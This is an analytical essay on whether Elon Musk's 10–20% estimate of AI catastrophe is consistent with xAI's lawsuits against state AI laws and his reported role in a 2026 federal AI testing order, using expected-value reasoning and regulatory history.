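# Is a 10–20% estimate of AI catastrophe consistent with opposing safety regulation?

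## What the estimate says and what consistency requires

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Several prominent people in the field put theirs at 10% or higher. Some people with estimates in that range have also opposed safety regulation, which here means legal rules intended to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Whether the two positions are consistent depends partly on logic and partly on what a given rule would do.

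The usual example is Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it through xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Musk has put the risk at 10–20%. His record on regulation is mixed. He backed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, but xAI has since sued two states over AI laws.

### The charge

In November 2024, when Musk was about to become an adviser to President Trump, the Axios article *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) pointed to a "contradiction". Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute and argues for caution about AI, was counting on Musk to press for tight controls, while Trump's "anti-woke" supporters were counting on him to keep guardrails off.

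Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, made a harsher complaint in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, published in July 2025. He wrote that Musk had gone from one of the first industry leaders to warn about AI to "the most reckless of the AI leaders". He cited Musk's remark at the launch of Grok 4 that, even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also objected that xAI had either skipped or poorly performed the safety checks that other developers run before a release.

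Then in May 2026 Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off an executive order on oversight of powerful new models. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026) reports that Musk called such an account false and said he had not known what was in the order. By September the analyst Jerry Yang had made the charge in a headline, *Elon Musk's AI safety push clashes with regulation* (2026).

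The charge of inconsistency is strongest when AI is compared with aircraft. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If the same person then lobbied against inspections, observers would conclude that he did not believe his own number or did not much care about the passengers.

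Opposing rules on content is not evidence of indifference to extinction. CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?* (2025) called Musk's position "fairly consistent (even if bifurcated)", because he wanted controls against existential risk and objected to controls on hate speech and misinformation. Opposition to rules aimed at catastrophe still needs explaining.

Musk is not the only person who faces this question. Sacks, who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, co-hosts the All-In podcast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his post *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In podcast* that the hosts repeatedly agreed existential risk from AI is real while attacking the people who worry about it.

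### What Musk has said, and what the number counts

Musk gave the estimate at the Abundance Summit in March 2024. He said there was "some chance that it [AI] will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, that the chance was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". He added that the probable positive scenario outweighed the negative one.

At a conference in Riyadh that October, Musk said more loosely that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance that "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). In early 2025 he told Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation" and an 80% chance of a good outcome. He also told Senator Ted Cruz that AI had a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity, possibly within "5 to 10 years", according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz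 Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

Musk's most recent statement on the risk is less definite than some accounts of it. In July 2026, the interviewer in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) asked Musk about the 10–20% figure twice. He first answered that there was still risk and "It's not zero", and the second time he talked about the heat death of the universe. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript site's summary, reports that Musk maintains the 10–20% estimate, but only the interviewer gives a number in the interview exchange.

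Musk has kept the figure the same while changing the event it refers to, from the end of humanity to things going "bad" to annihilation. He has not published a derivation that lists routes to disaster with a probability for each, and he has not said which policies he assumes. Those policies matter because if his estimate of about 15% already allows for governments stepping in, the risk without any rules is higher than 15%.

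Other people's estimates are close to Musk's but cover different outcomes. Axios reports Hinton's 10–20% as a chance of human extinction, and the 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Some people count humanity's loss of control over society as doom, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Musk evidently does not, since he told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years while also predicting an age of abundance. On the broader definition, his p(doom) would be well above 20%.

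Hinton says that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Musk's first figure drew on Hinton's, so the two are not independent evidence for 10–20%. But the charge of inconsistency can still hold if the number is wrong, as long as the person giving the estimate believes it.

### Three senses of "consistent"

Two statements are logically consistent if both can be true. "AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone" and "this bill should fail" easily meet this standard, just as a doctor can think a patient is gravely ill and still refuse to prescribe a particular drug. If critics meant only that the two statements contradict each other, they would be wrong.

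In a more demanding sense, two views are consistent only if it is reasonable to hold both on the evidence. The doctor needs grounds for thinking that the drug is useless, harmful or too costly, and an opponent of a bill needs grounds for thinking the same of the bill.

The remaining sense of consistency concerns conduct. Someone who opposes a rule because it is badly designed should be willing to back a better one, and should take precautions that don't depend on a law. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, from June 2026, Mowshowitz urged readers to watch who reacted to the order in line with their stated principles and who was "suddenly changing their tune". Most of Marcus's criticisms of Musk also concern conduct. Inconsistent conduct reflects badly on the person but does not weaken their argument against a bill.

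### A test for a single rule

Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe without the rule and p₁ the probability with it. Let V be the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, and C the full cost of the rule, including compliance, delayed products and any power that officials may abuse. Then a person who wants the best expected result should support the rule if

(p₀ − p₁)V > C

The bracket is the effect of the rule on the risk. It can be positive, zero or negative.

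Regulators already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation uses a "value of a statistical life" of about $13 million. This means that 10,000 people who would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. For 340 million Americans, V comes to about $4.4 quadrillion.

If p₀ = 15% and a rule removes a tenth of the risk, then p₁ = 13.5%. The benefit is 1.5% of $4.4 quadrillion, or about $66 trillion, which is roughly twice what the United States produces in a year. A rule that costs $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.0023 percentage points, or about 0.015% of the original risk.

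These figures are too favorable to rely on. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as the extra pay that workers accept for slightly dangerous jobs, and people's willingness to pay does not keep rising in proportion to the risk. At $13 million a life, removing 1.5 percentage points of risk is worth $195,000 to each American, including children, which is more than most households could pay. But the calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born. A useful check is how far V can fall before the conclusion changes.

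| Value at stake (V) | Worth of cutting the risk from 15% to 13.5% | Cut at which a $100 billion rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $4.4 quadrillion | $66 trillion | 0.0023 points |
| A tenth of that | $6.6 trillion | 0.023 points |
| A hundredth of that | $660 billion | 0.23 points |

Even in the bottom row the rule pays for itself more than six times over.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion more carefully. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In an early draft, Jones compared this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

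In his full model, people give up consumption to pay for safety, which addresses the worry that households could not afford it. In most of the cases he ran, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety was justified even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year.

The amount the model recommends spending depends heavily on its inputs. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, by Joachim Klement, summarises several of the results. In the baseline, where spending can halve the risk, the best amount is about four times the US defence budget. With half the baseline risk, it is 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%, and if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it is 29.5%. Jones notes that the case for spending depends on how effective it is, and effectiveness is the bracketed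 term in the formula. His results do not show that any particular law would have an effect.

### When a rule might raise the risk

Suppose p₀ is still 15% and a rule has a 60% chance of working as intended, which would lower the risk to 14%. It has a 40% chance of backfiring, perhaps because careful developers fall behind careless ones, which would raise the risk to 17%. The expected risk with the rule is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 17 = 15.2%. The rule therefore raises expected risk by 0.2 percentage points, a loss of almost $9 trillion at the full value of V, before compliance costs. If success and backfire would change the risk by these amounts, the rule is worth opposing whenever the chance of backfire is above one in three.

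Someone very frightened of AI could reason this way, and at least one person seems to have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%. Mowshowitz reported that while the May 2026 draft of the testing order seemed to have been abandoned, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, agreed that the particular regime it proposed was probably worse than nothing.

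The size of p(doom) limits how much good a rule can do, since no rule can remove more risk than there is. If p₀ were 0.01%, removing a tenth of it would be worth about $44 billion, and an opponent could reject a $100 billion rule on cost alone. At 15%, an opponent could rarely reject a rule on those grounds if it worked moderately well. But p(doom) doesn't tell us whether a rule works. An opponent with a high estimate therefore has to argue that the rule would do nothing, that it would backfire, or that its costs are enormous.

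### "The good outcome outweighs the bad"

Musk's general reasons for going ahead are different. One is that the upside is worth the gamble. The Economist's interviewer asked whether he would board one of his own rockets with a 10–20% chance of being killed, and he replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." He also said that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance is the most likely outcome.

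A gamble can be terrible even with an 80% chance of a good outcome, so the good outcome being most likely proves little. A rocket passenger also risks only himself, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others. Still, researchers have seriously studied whether a gamble of this size could be worth taking, and the answer depends on what the benefits would be.

Jones took up the question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest illustration AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how many years, T, to go on using it before it stops. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, society maximises

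e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

where the first factor is the chance of surviving T years and the second is the value of life at the income then reached. The best T is 40 years. Consumption is by then about 55 times higher, and the chance of having died out along the way is one in three.

This tolerance for risk comes almost entirely from the logarithm, which keeps rising however rich people get. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1. Society then stops after four or five years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. Satisfaction now has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. A one-off gamble for infinite riches would be worth taking only if the risk were below one in seven, or about 14%, which falls inside Musk's range. So "amazing abundance",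 the benefit Musk usually names, may or may not be enough to justify the risk.

Jones makes an exception for longer life. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do, so an AI that greatly reduced mortality could make large existential risks acceptable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on that exception. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning old age and disease. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting stance). In the simplest version, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, where p is the probability of catastrophe, L₀ is the years a person has left without superintelligence, and L₁ is the years they have left with it if catastrophe is avoided. For someone with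 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, that holds for any p up to 97%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His fuller models add progress in safety research, discounting of the future, quality of life and diminishing value for very long lives, and under them accepting a high probability of catastrophe is still often the better choice. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that the person-affecting stance is not the one he would endorse all things considered, and he warned at the top of the online version that it leaves out other important factors. Those omissions matter a lot to anyone who cares about future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, a critical reply, Olle Häggström called the accelerationism he found in the paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

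So far, the comparison has been between launching and never launching. But if we accept Bostrom's simplest model, we can also use it to evaluate a safety rule. A rule that makes the launch safer lowers p without changing the 1,400 years, so each percentage point it removes adds 14 years to average life expectancy. The same reduction in risk is more valuable when the benefits of a successful launch are larger, so even someone willing to launch has good reason to want safety checks first.

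In Bostrom's model, delay could count against a rule. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and on his premises each of them misses the chance of a far longer life. At a risk of 15%, a rule that caused a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point to make up for those deaths. A one-month delay would require a cut of about 0.05 points. For many settings of the model, Bostrom prefers to move fast towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, which is the kind of claim about a rule's effect that an opponent of regulation needs.

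### "It cannot be stopped"

Musk's other reason is resignation. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told The Economist. He cited his own history. He had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a rival. The result was faster progress, which he says he did not intend. He also thinks Chinese companies may lead at some point, and pointed out that Washington has no authority over them.

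All of this may be true, but it bears on proposals to ban or halt AI, and most safety regulation does neither. If powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does, then p₀ and p₁ both apply to worlds in which it arrives, and the lower probability is still better. Musk accepted this in the same interview when he said that the one thing left to try was to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome", and he proposed that rival companies test each other's new models before release.

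The argument is stronger against a rule that works only if everyone obeys it. A law that binds American developers does not directly affect a model trained in China, and it could make things worse if it slowed the more careful side. But a law with partial coverage can still reduce the total risk. Suppose half of a 15% risk comes from American companies, and a law removes a tenth of that half while leaving the rest unchanged. The total risk falls by 0.75 percentage points, which is worth about $33 trillion at the full value of V and $330 billion at a hundredth of it. To reject a law that costs $100 billion on these grounds, an opponent would have to show that it shifts so much development to less careful developers that most of the gain disappears.

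## State laws: the bill Musk supported and the laws his company challenged

California's SB 1047 would have applied only to companies that did business in the state and developed the largest models. Musk still supported it, although it would have burdened xAI, which was building models of that size.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, and costly modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent very large harms, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.

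According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly and have a written safety and security protocol in place. The developer then had to test the model, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. California's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules, although late amendments mostly limited fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

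People disagreed about how burdensome the bill was. Brookings (2024) noted that descriptions ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian" and attributed some of the dispute to possible misrepresentations of the text. Mowshowitz, a supporter, wrote on his thezvi blog that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. He said that the decision was a tough call and would upset some people. He argued that the state should regulate AI as it regulates any product or technology that may endanger the public, and said he had been making that argument for more than 20 years. According to Fortune (2024), the bill would also have protected whistleblowers and made companies liable if their AI ran out of control.

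### Estimates and positions

Hinton, whose estimate Musk had borrowed, also backed the bill. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, did too, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic first asked for changes and helped to shape the final version. Amodei, its chief executive, who gives the 25% figure, then offered cautious support, saying the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

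Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill and has put the risk below 0.01%. Those two positions are easy to reconcile, because with an estimate that low he can reject an expensive law on cost alone.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. It also said that the federal government should set such rules.

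A preference for federal law is a good reason to oppose a state bill if the bill makes a federal law less likely, or if a federal law is on its way. Neither was obviously true in 2024. Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, so the realistic alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule. Preferring federal law was therefore not enough for someone who accepted Altman's statement. They also needed to show that waiting for Congress would leave people safer than acting in California.

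### The objections and the veto

Meta argued in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger open-source models, rely on standards that did not exist and fragment regulation.

The open-source complaint had a real basis, because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot switch off the copies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the shutdown duty applied only to models a company directly controlled. This exempted downloaded copies, but developers of open models still faced liability for some of what others did with them. The bill dealt with the lack of standards by letting each developer write its own protocol, which made it workable in 2024 but also allowed a careless developer to write a weak protocol.

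Trade groups still called the amended bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to what the bill targeted.

Newsom argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous (quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*). He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them (quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

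The complaint about use is persuasive for many harms, since a model that sorts job applications needs different rules from one that recommends films. The complaint is much weaker for catastrophic harms, because the same general model can write a birthday poem and help someone design a pathogen. The danger depends on what the model can do, and in 2024 the scale of training was the best early sign of that.

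Newsom's objection about small models is a reason to add to SB 1047, which would have missed part of the risk. Only the "false sense of security" would have raised the risk, and only if the bill led people to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable. There was therefore little protection for a false sense of security to weaken. Newsom may have been right that a better bill was possible, and he signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. But someone with a 15% estimate would have needed a stronger argument than his to prefer a year without either.

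### What xAI has sued over

Newsom signed another AI law, AB 2013, in the week of the veto. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law has no penalties of its own, though the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

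xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It makes three claims:

- Forcing a company to reveal trade secrets without compensation is an unconstitutional taking of property.
- Forcing it to publish anything about its data is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.
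- The law is too vague about how much detail it demands.

California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to disclose. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

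xAI filed the second suit on 9 April 2026, challenging Colorado's SB 24-205. That law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated decisions about things like loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. xAI raised six constitutional claims. The main one, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, was that developing a model is an "expressive act", so the state may not make a company change its training data and instructions to suit official views. The Justice Department intervened on 24 April. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, it alleged that the law compels developers to discriminate by protected characteristics while permitting discrimination that promotes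 diversity. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, told Government Technology that the law's whole point was to prevent discrimination.

No court has ruled on those claims. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it within days. The legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The pause on enforcement also covers the replacement. LawFuel reports that the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI must request within 28 days of the state finishing its rules. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on those rules for 26 October, and enforcement was still suspended that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

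In July 2026 xAI sued a third state, Minnesota, over its ban on tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI argued that it restricts too much lawful speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge denied an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and that xAI appealed.

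### A different kind of law

None of the three laws is safety regulation in the sense used here. Neither a summary of training data nor a rule on fair lending will stop a model from helping to make a weapon. If such a law has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, even someone who puts that risk at 50% can consistently oppose it.

There is also good evidence that xAI drew this distinction before it went to court. In July 2025 it said it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes that chapter as relevant to the few providers of the most advanced models. The other chapters cover transparency and copyright. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI said it "supports AI safety" but considered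 other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

Signing placed little extra burden on xAI, because the AI Act already imposed safety duties on providers of the most advanced models. Signatories also gained some legal certainty about how to meet those duties. Still, xAI chose to accept the chapter on catastrophic risk when it could have refused the whole code.

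| Rule | Main subject | Position of Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Catastrophic harm | Musk endorsed it |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Severe risks from advanced models | xAI agreed to sign |
| EU code, other two chapters | Documentation, copyright | xAI declined |
| AB 2013 (California) | Training data | xAI sued |
| SB 24-205 (Colorado, repealed) | Discrimination | xAI sued |
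| HF 1606 (Minnesota) | Fake nude images | xAI sued |
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic harm | No known position |

The table fits the defence very well until its last row. It fits less well with the reason Musk gave in 2024. He compared AI with any product that may endanger the public, and did not say that the state should regulate it only where it might kill millions. The laws on ordinary products include labels, duties of care and bans on harmful uses. Tyler Whitmer and Ben Rashkovich, lawyers at a nonprofit that opposes xAI in the California case, call AB 2013 the equivalent of an ingredient label. They point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that food and drug makers fought such rules for decades. Musk's p(doom) is consistent with the lawsuits, but his product-safety principle is consistent with them only if it has exceptions that he has not spelled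 out.

### The patchwork complaint

The defence also depends on why xAI objects. In the Colorado case, xAI complained that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" could hamper innovation and deter competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026). The wording closely follows the statement Colorado governor Jared Polis issued when he signed the law with reservations. News From The States reports that xAI quoted him with approval and objected to the law's "onerous, nationwide requirements".

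The objection to a patchwork of state laws is unrelated to discrimination and applies to any state law that affects a product sold nationally, including California's SB 1047. If a patchwork is reason enough to strike down a state law, Musk should not have endorsed that bill.

He could coherently answer that a patchwork is one drawback among several, worth accepting for a law that prevents catastrophe but not for a law on hiring software. In the terms of the earlier test, differing state rules raise C without changing the effect on the risk, and at a p(doom) of 15% a moderately effective rule can be justified even if C is very large. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way when it endorsed SB 53 in an announcement that also said federal law was a better home for frontier safety than a "patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Illinois's safety bill, SB 315,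 in 2026 while asking for a "common baseline" among states.

State AI safety laws also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, replaced the text of the RAISE Act with language that matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A developer that complies with one law therefore already meets many of the other's requirements.

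### How far the First Amendment claims reach

A bigger problem for the defence is that a lawsuit against one kind of law can lead courts to strike down another. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely largely on disclosure, requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the risk to such laws depends on the standard the appeals court applies to AB 2013. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which a state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal used an intermediate standard, and California wants an even more lenient one. A broad ruling for strict scrutiny could expose almost any disclosure law to challenge.

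SB 1047 would also have been open to challenge, at least in part, because it required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety protocols. The Colorado theory could extend to training requirements as well. If building a model is expressive, then a rule that makes a developer train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons also interferes with expression. A court could well uphold such a rule, since preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as a state can have, but the state would have to defend it in court.

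xAI's other two arguments against AB 2013 are less threatening. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so a victory on the taking of property would barely touch it, and a ruling on vagueness would concern AB 2013's own wording. xAI could have relied on those two and left the speech claim out. Lawyers usually plead every argument that might win, so its presence says little about Musk's view of SB 53. It does show that nobody at the company thought the danger to safety laws worth giving up an argument for.

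How much the suit matters depends on its chance of succeeding. Rashkovich told Transformer that the courts would probably favor California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also supports the state in the case, compared the suit to an existential risk because it is unlikely to succeed but would be very harmful if it did. If the states' disclosure laws together lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the suit has a 5% chance of ending them, the suit adds 0.005 points to the expected risk. That is a loss of about $220 billion at the full value of V and $2.2 billion at a hundredth of it. Both inputs are guesses. Protecting xAI's trade secrets might be worth the added risk at the lower value, but almost certainly not at the full value.

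### Silence on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 was the obvious law for Musk to support next, because it dealt with the same dangers as SB 1047, required less of developers and came from the same senator. The United States Studies Centre named xAI among the few companies whose models met SB 53's thresholds. A California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic as a supporter and several business groups as opponents.

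Musk and xAI have no known public position on it. The Future of Life Institute checked in November 2025 for its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), and again for the 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June. Both times it listed "No public stance" for xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal preemption of state laws. The 2026 index lists the same for Illinois's SB 315.

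xAI was willing to sue three states over laws that have little to do with catastrophe, but it said nothing for or against the laws that do. Its silence does not show that it opposed them, since companies stay out of most legislative fights. xAI also does not seem to have made up for this silence with precautions of its own. The institute's reviewers gave it an F in July 2026 and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Missing information may explain part of that grade, because xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

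## The federal testing order of May and June 2026

In May 2026 several news organisations reported that Musk had helped stop a federal measure on pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Musk denied this. David Sacks was the measure's clearest opponent.

### Sacks and his alliance with Musk

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until late March 2026 and later chaired the President's science council. He wanted light federal rules and preemption, meaning federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. CIO Dive reported that he warned technology leaders about overregulation in 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI rules. Trump signed an order on preempting state AI laws that December. In March 2026, Sacks said Congress could pass a single national framework within months, with Democratic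 votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

The best-known sign that Musk sided with Sacks is a one-word post. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Sacks called him a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Musk then endorsed Sacks. Musk and Sacks are old colleagues from PayPal, and the quarrel was as much about Hoffman's politics as about AI, so the post is weak evidence of what Musk thinks of testing.

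### The draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, and gave access only to selected partners. The White House began to draft an order in response. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), describes a voluntary system in which companies would show the government their frontier models up to 90 days before public release. Agencies would test the models for dangerous abilities and prepare defences before hackers or foreign governments could use those abilities. The draft said that nothing in its section on this system authorised mandatory licensing.

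Most of the order directed the government to secure its own computers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, judged it about as modest as a federal intervention on frontier AI could be. The draft largely built on voluntary testing agreements that developers already had with the Commerce Department.

Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists wanted the government to go further and require testing. Other companies thought 90 days was too long. Industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

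### Who persuaded the President?

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Hours before it was due to start, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Politico's account centres on Sacks. Officials had briefed him that week and thought he would support the order. On Wednesday night he began raising objections, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff. The Post also named Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as did Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, which quoted a source dismissing the order as "just something doomers wanted".

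| Account | Who intervened | When Musk spoke to Trump |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, in *Silicon override* | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg | Thursday afternoon, according to one source |
| Axios | Sacks and some in the industry; Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning |
| Semafor | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg | No time given |
| Politico, by Cai and colleagues | Sacks, with opposition from other industry leaders | No mention of Musk |
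| Musk's own statement | Not Musk | Only after Trump had declined to sign |

Musk wrote in his denial, "I still don't know what was in that executive order," and said that Trump spoke to him only after deciding, according to an AFP report in Gulf News. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg's conversation came after the decision.

The Post's timeline partly supports Musk's account. Trump announced the postponement on Thursday morning. The Post's source said that Trump spoke with Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon and then told his staff the order could not move forward. Musk could therefore have spoken to him too late to cause the postponement but early enough to make Trump's decision firmer. Axios' timing would contradict Musk's account, unless there was more than one call.

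It is also plausible that Musk had not read the draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI, as the companies invited to the signing. But Musk could have warned the president against "vetting" without having read the text, and he did not say he would have supported the order.

The four reports rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the reports can't be treated as independent. Officials who had worked on the order had a reason to blame outsiders, and Musk, who had warned about AI for years, had a reason to deny killing a safety measure. The evidence against Sacks is much stronger, because all four reports mention his involvement and Politico's describes it in detail.

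If the Post is right, Musk opposed a mild voluntary scheme because it might slow development, and he would need one of the arguments below to reconcile that with his estimate. If Musk is right, he took no position on the order. He could then be criticized, less seriously, for not finding out what was in the main federal proposal on testing despite seeing a 10–20% chance of disaster. Neither account shows that he opposes testing in general.

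### The order Trump signed

Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it on 2 June without a ceremony.

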